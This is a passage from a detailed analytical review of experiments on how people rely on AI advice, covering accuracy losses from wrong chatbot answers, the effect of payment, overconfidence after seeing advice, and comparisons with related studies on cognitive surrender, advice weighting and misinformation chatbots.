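|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, unpaid | 27.8% | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| AI, unpaid | 10.5% | 87.8% | 1.7% |
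| Baseline, paid | 26.9% | 32.4% | 40.7% |
| AI, paid | 16.0% | 76.2% | 7.8% |

The average unpaid participant without AI got 1.7 questions right and 2.4 wrong, and withheld an answer on the other 1.9. With AI, the averages were 0.6 right, 5.3 wrong and 0.1 withheld.

Wrong answers given in place of "I don't know" can't have lowered accuracy, because "I don't know" already counts as not correct. Suppose that someone working alone would get the turtle right, get the hairstyle wrong and write "I don't know" for the other four questions, scoring one out of six. If AI advice only leads them to replace the four "I don't know" answers with wrong ones, they still score one out of six. Their score falls only if they also give up the right answer about the turtle.

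Some people in the AI group must therefore have given up answers that would have been right. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate how many. Without AI, the unpaid AI group in Study 3 would have got about 27.8% of the questions right, but it got 10.5% right. At least 17.3% of its answers must have changed from right to not right, which is about one answer per person and more than 60% of the answers that would have been right. In Study 4, where everyone saw the advice, the loss was more than 70%. Hardly any of these answers can have become "I don't know", because the AI groups so rarely gave that answer. The true losses are probably a little higher, because the advice must also have helped a few people, such as those who read that the turtle was green.

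In the unpaid groups of Study 3, wrong answers rose by 47 percentage points, while withheld answers fell by about 30 points and right answers by about 17. In Study 2, where the baseline group withheld answers less often, right answers fell slightly more than withheld ones (18 points against 16).

All of these findings come from comparing groups. The researchers did not ask anyone for an answer before offering the advice, so they never observed a person change a right answer to a wrong one. The Next Web's statement that some people who would have been right "asked the AI and became wrong" is therefore an inference, though a sound one.

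### What copying alone would have scored

The authors report how often people asked for advice, but not how often their answers matched it. The calculation below, which is not in the paper, is a rough check using only the 18 recorded replies and the authors' scoring key.

Each of the 18 replies was equally likely to come up, and only the green turtle reply is clearly right, so someone who copied every reply would average 1/18, or 5.6%. The reply that describes the uniform as white with dark blue trim is arguable, because a coder who accepted "white" could reasonably reject "white and blue". If both replies count, the average rises to 2/18, or 11.1%.

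The unpaid AI groups scored 10.0%, 10.5% and 7.2%, all within this range. The lowest score comes from Study 4, where nobody could avoid the advice. In Studies 2 and 3, people answered roughly one question in ten without asking for the advice, and presumably did better on those. If they did as well as the baseline group on those questions and copied the AI on the rest, both groups would have scored between about 8% and 13%.

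The Study 4 result also suggests that the coders did not usually accept the arguable reply, the white uniform. If they had, and most people copied the advice, accuracy should have been close to 11%, but it was clearly lower. Someone who copied all the advice would therefore probably have scored about 6%. On that basis, unpaid participants in Study 4 followed the advice for roughly nine answers in ten, assuming they did as well as the baseline group on the rest.

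People who ignored the advice would have scored about 27%, so most people cannot have ignored it. But a score close to the benchmark does not prove that they copied it word for word. Someone might have read that the ship's figurehead was a crocodile and typed "alligator".

### What counted as a right answer

The authors scored answers generously. For most questions, the answer key lists a full answer and several shorter ones that also count. Monica's vehicle is a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo, but "a car" is enough, as is "a cat" for Asenath's pet. The turtle can be green, brown or blue, the uniform white or red, and the figurehead a monster, a griffin, a dragon or a bird. Only the hairstyle question requires a fairly specific answer, a braid that goes around the head.

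Someone who had seen none of the films could guess several of these answers correctly. Green is the obvious guess for a turtle, and a cat is a common pet. Most people would first guess that a vehicle was a car, and many football teams play in white or red. The baseline group's average of 1.7 right answers is therefore weak evidence that people remembered anything about the films.

This weakens one of the paper's stronger claims, that people with AI "abandoned answers they knew, or could have reached". They could have reached those answers, because the baseline group did, but it is much less clear that they knew them. Someone who would have guessed "green" but typed "grey" after reading the advice has given up a good guess rather than something they remembered. Swapping a guess for what looks like information is also more reasonable than giving up a memory.

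The key also penalizes specific answers, which works against the AI group. A participant without AI who types "a car" is marked right, while one who reads in the AI's reply that Monica drives a 2007 Fiat 500 and types "Fiat 500" is marked wrong, although both may know only that she drives something ordinary. The key can occasionally favor the AI group, because it also accepts "an old car", which a participant could have typed as a loose paraphrase of the reply's "older-model Fiat 500".

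This one question could account for much of the fall in accuracy. Each question is worth almost 17 percentage points, so the effect would be large if most of the baseline group typed "a car" and most of the AI group named a model. The paper reports accuracy only for all six questions together, but the data are online, so a breakdown by question could show whether it did.

Some evidence suggests that the baseline groups did better than blind guessing. In Study 3, paid participants without AI attempted nine percentage points fewer of the questions than unpaid ones, but the share they got right was only one point lower. If they had dropped answers at random, it would have been almost four points lower. In Study 4, paid participants attempted five points fewer and got just as many right. People apparently dropped mostly answers that would have been wrong, so they had some sense of which guesses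 were good. But these differences are small enough to be chance, and payment may also have made people think harder about the answers they gave.

### How payment changed accuracy

Paying people for accuracy raised the accuracy of those who had AI advice by about seven percentage points in Studies 2 and 4 and by between five and six in Study 3. None of these gains is likely to be due to chance. Among people without AI, payment raised accuracy by six points in Study 2 and made no real difference in Studies 3 and 4. The authors' figures for Study 4 show that payment helped when advice was available, although they write at one point that it helped when advice was "unavailable".

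Payment therefore improved accuracy more in the AI groups than in the baseline groups (a positive interaction). The difference was 1.5 points in Study 2, 6.3 in Study 3 and 7.2 in Study 4, and it was statistically significant in Studies 3 and 4. The average, weighted towards the more precise estimates, is roughly five points, with a 95% range from about two to eight. The authors did not predict this result, but it is easy to explain, because people who are paid can decide to stop following advice, but payment can't help them recall a film they have never seen.

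Paid participants also asked for advice less often, on an average of 4.93 of the six questions in Study 2, compared with 5.44 for unpaid participants, and 4.53 compared with 5.27 in Study 3. The authors suggest that this explains the gain in accuracy, but it probably explains only part of it. Paid participants in Study 3 answered an extra 12% of the questions without advice. If they did as well on those as the paid baseline group, their accuracy would have risen by two or three points, about half the actual gain. Asking less could explain more of the gain if people skipped the advice mainly on questions they could answer themselves. But payment also raised accuracy in Study 4, where nobody could skip the advice, so some people must have read it and rejected it.

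Paid participants in Study 4 also seem to have been selective about which advice they rejected. Suppose they had ignored the advice on randomly chosen questions, answered those as they would have without AI, and otherwise behaved like the unpaid AI group. Because the paid baseline group withheld 39% of answers, participants who withheld only 7% could have ignored the advice on at most about 18% of questions. Their accuracy would then have been about 11%, but it was 14%. The most likely explanation is that they rejected the advice more often when they had a better answer.

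Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, offer a simple model of why money should reduce copying. A person can either accept an AI's answer or work one out, which takes effort. Let *P*(AI) be the chance that the AI is right and *P*(H) the chance that the person would be right alone. Let *γ* be the reward for a right answer, *β* the penalty for a wrong one and *λ* the cost of the effort, all in cents. Accepting the AI's answer is at least as good a choice when

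*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*).

In the film study, *γ* and *β* were both ten cents. If thinking about a question feels as bad as losing two cents, the last term is 0.1, so copying the AI is the better choice even when one's own answer is up to ten percentage points more likely to be right. Larger stakes make this term smaller. With no money at stake and no other reason to care about being right, any effort makes copying the better choice.

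In the model, people must always answer, and they know how reliable the AI is. Participants in the film study didn't know this. Someone who believed the AI was right 80% of the time would have copied it whatever the stakes, unless they were more than 80% sure of their own answer. Payment rewards people for acting on their beliefs about the AI, but it doesn't correct those beliefs.

### What the wrong answers cost

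The authors do not report what participants won or lost under the payment rule, but the averages follow from the shares of right and wrong answers. Six questions at ten cents each make 60 cents. The paid groups in Study 3 therefore averaged

- without AI: 60 × (0.269 − 0.324) ≈ −3 cents
- with AI: 60 × (0.160 − 0.762) ≈ −36 cents

Anyone could have avoided a loss by writing "I don't know" six times. The results were similar in the other two experiments. Without AI, the average loss was about 7 cents in Study 2 and 4 cents in Study 4. With AI, it was between 38 and 39 cents in both.

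The payment rule has the same form as the "net score" that Kalai and colleagues describe for testing language models, which adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong one. It reflects harm that accuracy doesn't measure. AI advice cost the average paid participant in Study 3 about 33 cents, about 7 from having fewer right answers and 26 from having more wrong ones. Many of those wrong answers were to questions where people without AI would have withheld an answer and lost nothing.

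When participants in the paid baseline group answered, they were right 45% of the time, a little below the 50% needed to break even. In the paid AI group, only 17% of attempted answers were right. These participants lost money on average because they kept answering despite the on-screen reminders.

### Willingness and capacity

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude from the effect of payment that "what AI changes is willingness, not capacity". In their view, people with AI can still use their own judgment but don't bother unless they have a reason to. Ten cents a question was enough to improve people's answers, which supports this view. If reading the advice had left them unable to think of anything else, money could not have helped.

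Payment only partly closed the accuracy gap between the baseline and AI groups. The gap narrowed from 17 to 11 points in Study 3 and from 20 to 13 in Study 4, but only from 18 to 16 in Study 2. The authors point out that the sums were small and that larger ones might have done more. But some participants may have been willing to use their own judgment and decided that the AI was probably right. For others, reading that the turtle was grey may have made it harder to think of "green", which would be a small loss of capacity. The experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

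Relying less on an AI does not always improve answers. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 Prolific participants to identify objects in distorted pictures, either by accepting an AI's suggestion or by solving the picture themselves. Without a bonus for working alone, participants accepted 50.5% of the suggestions and got 64.3% of the pictures right. When the researchers moved part of the reward into a bonus for solving any picture correctly alone, acceptance fell to 13.0% and accuracy fell slightly, to 63.2%. When they offered the bonus only for pictures on which the AI had low confidence, acceptance fell to 19.9% and accuracy rose slightly, to 65.3%.

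The AI in the picture study was often right, so people who stopped accepting its suggestions lost good answers as well as bad ones. Some also clicked to solve a picture alone and then entered the AI's suggestion anyway to collect the bonus. In the film study, almost any departure from the advice helped or at least did no harm, so payment probably looks more useful there than it would with a better assistant. Payment doesn't reliably help even when the AI is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that a bonus for accurate fact-checking did not significantly raise overall accuracy or reduce over-reliance on wrong advice.

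The main weakness in the authors' conclusion is that they have no record of outside searches, so they cannot tell whether a paid participant who rejected "monkey" and typed "a cat" used judgment or a search engine. People in online surveys do sometimes get outside help. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) flagged 8% of participants in a five-minute Prolific survey as likely users of a language model, from signs such as copying the survey's text and pasting in text from elsewhere. Asking people not to look things up doesn't entirely prevent it. *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* asked online participants to answer six political questions without a search engine. They admitted to Googling an average of 0.14 answers each, but software recorded about 27% of them leaving the survey page, some no doubt for innocent reasons.

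Looking things up could have inflated the baseline group's accuracy, but probably not by enough to explain its lead over the AI group. If 8% of the unpaid baseline group in Study 3 had used a chatbot and got five of the six questions right, as ChatGPT-5.5 did, everyone else would have averaged about 23% instead of 28%, still more than twice the AI group's 10.5%.

Looking things up is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gains from payment. If payment had led many people to use a search engine, accuracy should also have risen in the paid baseline groups. It did rise in Study 2, but not in Studies 3 and 4, where the payment was harder to forget. The results of Studies 3 and 4 favor the paper's conclusion. But people with AI had a specific claim to check, and checking whether Asenath has a monkey is easier than searching with no idea of the answer.

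## How sure people felt

In Study 2, people with AI felt much surer of their answers than people without it, although they got far fewer right. After each film question, Marcoccia and colleagues asked, "How confident are you about your answer?" The gap in this table is average confidence minus accuracy.

| Group in Study 2 | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, unpaid | 29.6 | 27.6% | 2.0 |
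| AI, unpaid | 75.9 | 10.0% | 65.9 |
| Baseline, paid | 37.7 | 33.4% | 4.3 |
| AI, paid | 73.5 | 17.3% | 56.2 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy was 64 points wider in the unpaid AI group than in the unpaid baseline group. Higher confidence accounts for 46 of those points and lower accuracy for the other 18. If AI advice had not lowered accuracy, the AI group would still have been overconfident by about 48 points.

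Payment made people without AI eight points more confident and six points more accurate, so they had some reason to feel surer. In the AI group, payment raised accuracy by seven points, but confidence fell by two, which could be chance. AI advice raised confidence by 46 points without payment and by 36 with it. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = .006), and most of it comes from the rise in confidence among people without AI.

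The small drop in confidence in the AI group may only reflect that paid participants requested advice less often (on 82% of questions, compared with 91% for unpaid participants). If people who skipped the advice were as sure as the baseline group with the same payment, average confidence after seeing advice would be about 81 for both paid and unpaid participants. The true averages are probably a little lower, because people are likely to skip advice on questions where they already feel fairly sure.

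### How well calibrated people were

The unpaid baseline group's average confidence and accuracy differed by only two points, but a group's averages can match even when its members judge themselves badly. If one person rates their confidence in every answer at 50 and gets none right, while another rates theirs at 0 and gets half right, their average gap is zero. The baseline groups probably included both overconfident and underconfident people, because the published results imply that confidence varied much more from person to person than accuracy did. The standard deviation was about 31 points for individuals' average confidence and about 20 for their scores.

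The generous scoring may also have hidden some overconfidence. Someone who typed "a car" for Monica's vehicle got full credit, but might have given a low confidence rating because they didn't know which car it was. Stricter scoring would have lowered accuracy in the baseline group and widened the gap, bringing the result closer to the usual finding that people are overconfident on hard questions.

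Participants also rated their confidence when they answered "I don't know", and it isn't clear what those ratings mean. Most people would presumably choose a number near 0, but someone could choose 100 because they were certain that they didn't know. Low ratings would pull down the baseline group's average more than the AI group's, because the unpaid baseline group withheld 17% of its answers and the unpaid AI group withheld only 1%.

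Low confidence ratings on withheld answers can't explain much of the difference between the groups. If everyone rated withheld answers at 0, the unpaid baseline group would have averaged about 36 on the answers it gave, and the AI group about 77. The difference would shrink from 46 points to 41. The baseline group would still look well calibrated, because leaving out withheld answers also raises its accuracy, to about 33%.

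Participants were asked how confident they were, not what percentage chance an answer had of being right, so someone who chose 76 may have meant only "fairly sure". This makes gaps of 2 or 4 points hard to interpret, but it hardly matters for a gap of 66. Even someone who meant "a bit better than even" would have been far too optimistic about answers that were right one time in ten.

If the ratings are read as percentages, they also help to explain why people with AI stopped saying "I don't know". The paid AI group's average rating was 73.5, well above the 50% at which answering becomes the better choice, so most of its members felt sure enough to have good reason to answer. The authors suggest that AI may lower people's threshold for answering, but people would also stop saying "I don't know" if their threshold stayed the same and their confidence rose above it.

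The paid baseline group seems to have answered too readily by the same standard. Even if it rated every withheld answer at 0, its confidence in the answers it gave averaged at most 48. People in the group probably gave many answers with less than the 50% confidence needed to break even.

### Confidence in oneself or in the AI

Someone who reads the AI's claim that the turtle is grey and types "grey" is rating that claim as well as their own answer. If they think the AI is right three times in four, a rating of 75 makes sense even if they don't feel they know any more about *Momo*. Marcoccia and colleagues compare their result with earlier findings that searching the internet leads people to overrate their own knowledge. But they asked only one question about confidence, so they can't distinguish people's overconfidence in their own knowledge from their trust in the AI.

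In an experiment led by researchers at Aalto University in Finland, 246 people attempted 20 logic problems based on the US law school admission test (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*). They had to consult ChatGPT-4o at least once on each problem. Afterwards they estimated how many problems they had solved with the AI, how many they would have solved alone, and how many the AI would have solved by itself.

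| Problems solved, out of 20 | Participants' average estimate | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Person with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Person alone | 11.6 | 9.5, in an earlier sample of 3,543 people |

Participants overestimated ChatGPT the most, by about four problems, and their joint score with it by about three and a half. They probably overestimated their unaided ability too, but by less, and using ChatGPT did not increase that overestimate. Before the test, they had predicted that they would solve 11.6 problems alone.

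Fernandes and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 452 people, adding a group without AI and offering money for accurate self-assessment. People with AI still overestimated their scores.

Colombatto and colleagues found similar results in their event-planning experiments, where people rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI separately. In the second experiment, the researchers randomly chose who would see AI advice, from which they had secretly removed several important steps. They also warned participants that AI can make mistakes. People who saw the advice were still more confident in the AI than people who didn't, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

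Seeing the advice had no overall effect on people's confidence in themselves. The paper's abstract describes a boost to self-confidence, but the effect depended on how sure people were at the start. Compared with people who got no advice, those who started out unsure of themselves became somewhat surer, while those who started out sure became somewhat less so. The effect on unsure people could matter for the film study, where most participants started out unsure, but it doesn't seem to last. When participants later planned another event without AI, those who had seen advice were no more confident in themselves than the rest.

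In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), researchers found that people judging only a model also generally overestimated how often its answers were right. The model's own confidence was a better guide to accuracy. When the researchers matched the style of each explanation to the model's confidence, people judged all three models tested more accurately, but they were still less well calibrated than the models. Participants in the film study had no such help, because none of the 18 recorded replies expresses doubt about its answer.

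Together, these experiments suggest that the 76 in Study 2 mostly reflects trust in the AI. That makes it less worrying as a sign of what AI does to people's view of themselves, but just as worrying for the quality of their decisions, because someone who wrongly trusts a source will act on its errors as readily as someone who wrongly trusts their own memory.

### Similar confidence in good and bad advice

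*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 559 people worked on ten logic problems with an AI's help. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI solved exactly five. One group saw only the AI's answers, another had to view its full reasoning before revealing each answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning with the answer. This table compares the group that saw only answers with the 2024 experiment and the film study. The confidence averages for the logic problems are calculated from other figures in the two papers.

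| Experiment | AI answers that were right | People's answers that were right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems, 2024 | 68% | 65% | About 80 |
| Logic problems, 2026, answers only | 50% | 62% | About 81 |
| Film questions, Study 2, unpaid AI group | 6% to 11% | 10% | 76 |

The AI's accuracy falls from about two-thirds to a tenth or less, while people's confidence hardly changes. The tasks, models and participants all differed, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the pattern would fit people bringing a general level of trust in chatbots to each question and adjusting it only slightly when the answers are bad. Their overconfidence would then depend mainly on how accurate the AI is. People were overconfident by about 16, 19 and 66 points in the three experiments, and the 66 is therefore a poor estimate of overconfidence in ordinary AI use.

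People notice some errors. In the 2024 experiment, their confidence averaged 82 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right answer had the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 77 is close to the 76 in the film study, where nine in ten answers were wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues report only group averages for confidence, so it is unclear whether their participants were also a little less sure of their wrong answers.

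People in the film study might have been nearly as confident if the replies had been just "grey", without made-up details such as the turtle's nickname. In the 2026 experiment, people who saw only the AI's answers thought they had solved 7.9 problems out of ten. Those who also saw its full reasoning gave the same estimate, although they solved fewer (5.5 compared with 6.2). Summaries of the reasoning made people trust the AI more but did not significantly raise their estimated scores. However, that experiment tested logical arguments, and invented facts may affect confidence differently.

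Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to protect people from overconfidence. Robin Welsch, one of the Aalto researchers, went further, saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence" in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT. The evidence for his claim is fairly weak. In the 2024 experiment, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the differences in how much people overestimated. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on judging AI critically and using it in practice, had no clear relationship with overestimation. People also described their own knowledge in the questionnaire, so someone who tends to rate themselves generously would claim to understand AI and also expect a high score, without either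 causing the other.

A more likely reason for the overconfidence is that people did little to test the answers. According to HIIT, most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per problem, and many pasted in the question and accepted the result.

Access to AI doesn't always make people overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, the group with an ordinary AI assistant underestimated their scores by about half a question, and the group without AI by about one question. The differences among the five groups were small enough to be due to chance.

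### When advice makes people less sure

An experiment published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026 seems to contradict Study 2. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School in Canada found that people became less confident after seeing advice labeled as coming from an AI.

Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports that people's confidence was lower after they saw conflicting advice, and that it fell most among those who rejected the advice. Each of the 440 participants had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give them. They then predicted how much the other player had given in return and rated their confidence in that prediction. Next they saw what looked like an AI's estimate, which the researchers had deliberately always set above or below the participant's own prediction.

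The experiment had no group without advice, so some of the fall in confidence might have happened anyway, for example because people had second thoughts when they rated the same prediction again. But the two studies could both be right. Participants in the money experiment had already committed to an answer when the advice arrived, and it gave them a reason to doubt that answer. Many participants in the film study had no answer yet, so they took the one the advice gave them and then rated how sure they were of it.

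Timing isn't the only difference, because it also matters how sure people were before they saw the advice. An invented example shows how the same advice can raise one person's confidence and lower another's. Suppose the turtle could be any of six colors, and someone who has never seen *Momo* thinks there is a 30% chance that it is green and a 14% chance of each other color. They believe that the AI is right 80% of the time and that its errors are spread evenly over the five wrong colors, which gives it a 4% chance of naming any particular wrong color. If the AI answers "grey", Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, puts the chance of grey at

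(0.14 × 0.80) / (0.14 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.14 × 0.04) ≈ 0.77.

This person should switch from green to grey, and their confidence in their answer rises from 30% to 77%. A fan of the film might start out 90% sure of green, with 2% for each other color. If the fan gets the same reply and trusts the AI equally, they should still think green is the most likely color, but their confidence should fall to 65%.

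Most people in the film study were probably closer to the person who had never seen *Momo*, since average confidence in the unpaid baseline group was only 30. People who rejected the advice in the money experiment were more like the fan. Another result from Salvador fits this explanation. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved their prediction toward the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence.

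Marcoccia and colleagues find the rise in confidence surprising because advice that conflicts with a person's own view normally makes them less sure, and should make them more willing to withhold an answer. The turtle example suggests that the rise is less surprising. Conflicting advice does lower confidence in the original answer. For the person who has never seen the film, the chance of green falls from 30% to 8%. But participants rated their final answer, and by then many had probably replaced their own guess with the AI's.

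## Other experiments on following AI advice

The advice in the film study was nearly always wrong, so the results can't show how people would have used better advice. Other researchers have tested assistants that were always right, right about half the time, or only roughly accurate. People often followed wrong answers in these experiments too, but in some experiments they also lost accuracy by using good advice too little.

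### An assistant that was right half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) had the same assistant give some right answers and some wrong ones. They ran three experiments, at the Wharton School in Philadelphia and online, in which 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at reasoning puzzles. The seven puzzles came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

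Participants with AI had a chat window running GPT-4o next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to a random selection of puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it before typing their own answer.

In Study 1, 359 people took part in person. Those without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71.0% when the assistant was set to be right, 25 percentage points more, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, 14 points less (the paper's abstract gives 15). Since the assistant was right about half the time, people with AI solved about 51% overall, slightly more than people without it. Their average confidence in their answers was also higher, at 77 compared with 65.

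These figures include puzzles on which people never consulted the assistant. People opened the chat on only a little more than half of the puzzles, whereas unpaid participants in Study 2 of the film experiments asked for advice on 91% of questions. A likely reason is that a puzzle looks solvable with some thought, but people can't work out the color of a turtle in a film they haven't seen.

Shaw and Nave also write that correct responding was "over 16 times greater" when the assistant was right. That figure compares odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), not accuracy. In Study 1, accuracy was a little more than twice as high with right advice as with wrong advice, and the plain odds ratio was about five. The figure of 16 comes from a statistical model of all three studies that compares the same person on the same puzzle, which usually makes odds ratios bigger.

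### Why reports give both 73% and 80%

Reports of this research give two figures from the paper for how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers: 73% and about 80%. In Study 1, participants who consulted the assistant when it was wrong gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Across all three studies the figure was 73.2%, partly because the total includes a group who earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The figure for that group was 57.9%.

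Both figures exclude the puzzles on which people didn't consult the assistant. If those are included, people in Study 1 consulted the assistant and then gave its wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles it was set to get wrong.

Even 42% overstates how often the AI misled people. The assistant gave the wrong answer people tend to think of on their own, and people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who already believed the ball cost ten cents counts as having followed the assistant if they asked it and then typed "10". The 14-point drop is a better estimate of the harm, because it compares people with AI to similar people without it.

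Shaw and Nave call the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about the result, as when an accountant uses a calculator. They counted giving the AI's wrong answer as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading. Because they recorded participants' answers but not how much thought went into them, a participant who checked the AI's explanation, found it convincing and accepted it would count as having surrendered.

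In Study 1, participants rejected 20% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, so they were not completely uncritical. Shaw and Nave also point out that surrender can be sensible when the system is better than the person. GPT-4o with its ordinary settings might well have been better than these participants.

### Time pressure

In Study 2, 485 people worked with the assistant on all but one of the puzzles, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy almost as much on the puzzles with AI (from 51.9% to 38.9%) as on the puzzle without it (from 46.9% to 32.6%). People under time pressure did not consult the assistant more often, perhaps because typing a question and reading the reply took much of the 30 seconds.

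Shaw and Nave conclude that AI can reduce the effects of time pressure when it is right. They base this on people who chose to consult the assistant at least twice. Under time pressure, these people solved 71.3% of the puzzles on which the assistant was right, far more than people solved alone. Their accuracy was 9 points lower than that of similar users with unlimited time, compared with a 17-point gap among people who rarely or never used the assistant. But participants chose how much to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Correct advice did make people more accurate under time pressure, but when the researchers combined all three studies and included everyone, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both with correct advice and without AI.

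### Payment with feedback

In Study 3, 450 people took part online. About half received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and they learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw from the assistant, compared with 20.0% among the others. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were more selective, not just less trusting.

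| Group in Study 3 | Solved without AI | Solved when the AI was right | Solved when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback did not reduce how much accuracy people lost when the AI was wrong, compared with working alone. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points without payment and feedback, and by 19 points with them. The increase could be chance, because each person attempted only one puzzle without AI, but there is no sign that the loss shrank. People who were trying harder rejected more wrong advice, but they also got more puzzles right on their own, so they had more accuracy to lose.

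Payment narrowed this gap in Studies 3 and 4 of the film experiments, but hardly helped people without AI. The film study paid people without telling them which answers were right, so they could not find out during the experiment that the AI was unreliable. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so their results can't separate the effect of wanting to be right from the effect of noticing the assistant's errors.

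### Who resisted wrong answers

People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers. Across the three studies, someone whose trust was one standard deviation higher had 4.4 times the odds of giving the AI's wrong answer instead of rejecting it and solving the puzzle. For a person who would otherwise do each half the time, this means accepting the wrong answer about 81% of the time. But the researchers measured trust after the puzzles, so some people may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the assistant.

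People who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test or said they enjoyed hard thinking resisted more. For the same even-handed person, scoring one standard deviation higher on the intelligence test would lower acceptance to about 27%, and scoring one standard deviation higher on enjoyment of thinking would lower it to about 32%. These links were less consistent than the link with trust, and neither measure clearly predicted who followed the assistant in Study 2.

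This protection may not extend to the film questions, because nobody can work out by reasoning that Asenath's pet is a cat. In the bat-and-ball problem, a quick reasoner can catch the error by working out that a ten-cent ball would bring the total to $1.20.

Shaw and Nave's experiments support the film study's finding that wrong advice lowers accuracy. Participants typed their answers freely, but the researchers did not measure the film study's main outcome, how often people answered "I don't know". A wrong answer in the group without AI might have been a confident mistake or a guess by someone who would have preferred not to answer.

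### Advice that is useful but imprecise

Much advice is an estimate that can be more or less accurate, rather than simply right or wrong. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people in Milan watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second and judged which way most of them were going. They rated their confidence, saw an artificial adviser's judgment and confidence, and could then change their answer. After every trial, they saw the correct direction.

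The advisers were simulations built from each participant's own performance, not chatbots. One was right 20 percentage points more often than the participant, and another 20 points less often. The other five were equally accurate but differed in how confident they were or how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. On average, the advisers were about as accurate as the participants (45% compared with 46% in the first experiment).

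The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice:

influence = distance moved toward the adviser's answer / distance between the two original answers

An influence of 0 means ignoring the adviser, and 1 means copying it. When two people judge equally well and make independent errors, it is usually best to average their answers, which gives an influence of 0.5. Participants averaged 0.36. Even with the more accurate adviser, they gave more weight to their own answer.

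The advice still improved accuracy, from 42% to 51% in the first experiment and from 43% to 53% in the second. Unlike in the film study, accuracy did not fall significantly even with the least accurate adviser. But people missed much of the possible benefit from the best adviser. With the more accurate adviser in the first experiment, their accuracy rose by 16 points but remained 12 points below what a statistical model achieved with the same information.

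A simplified calculation shows why caution costs most with a good adviser. Suppose that the errors are independent and their typical squared sizes are *V*ₚ for the participant and *V*ₐ for the adviser. If the participant gives the advice a weight of *w*, the squared error of the combined answer averages

(1 − *w*)²*V*ₚ + *w*²*V*ₐ.

When the participant and the adviser judge equally well, giving the advice a weight of 0.36 makes the squared error only 8% larger than it would be at the best weight, 0.5. If the adviser's squared errors are a quarter as large as the participant's, the best weight is 0.8, and a weight of 0.4 gives twice the smallest possible squared error.

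In the second experiment, the researchers told participants how accurate both they and the adviser were, and the average influence was 0.35. Ignorance about the advisers therefore does not explain the caution. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares this to accepting that an expert generally knows more, but deciding a little too often that this case is an exception. Participants were also influenced too much by advisers with high average confidence, even when those advisers were no more accurate. In this they resembled the people in the film study, who saw only replies that expressed no doubt.

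### An assistant that was always right

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab asked people to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, and then to discuss each one with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer. The researchers started with 55 items and removed the six that the chatbot misjudged, so that it was right about all the rest. Participants could not decline to judge an item.

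The 67 people in the analysis each took part in three sessions over four weeks. Their accuracy was 21 points higher after talking to the chatbot than before. When their first judgment was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations, and when it was right, they kept it in 99%. Committing to an answer first therefore doesn't always make people stubborn, at least when persuasion can last as many as nine rounds.

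At the end of each session, participants judged new items without help. Their accuracy on these items was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first. The decline came almost entirely from fake items, which they increasingly mistook for real ones. Rani and colleagues see this as a sign that people came to depend on the chatbot.

The evidence for lasting harm is weaker than the 15-point figure suggests. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the figure as a decline from before the study, but both tests came right after people had used the chatbot. On items that people judged at the start of each session, before using the chatbot, accuracy fell by about 7 points over the four weeks, a drop that could be due to chance. The study also had no group that judged the news without ever using AI, and such a group might also have got worse by the third session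 because people were bored or tired.

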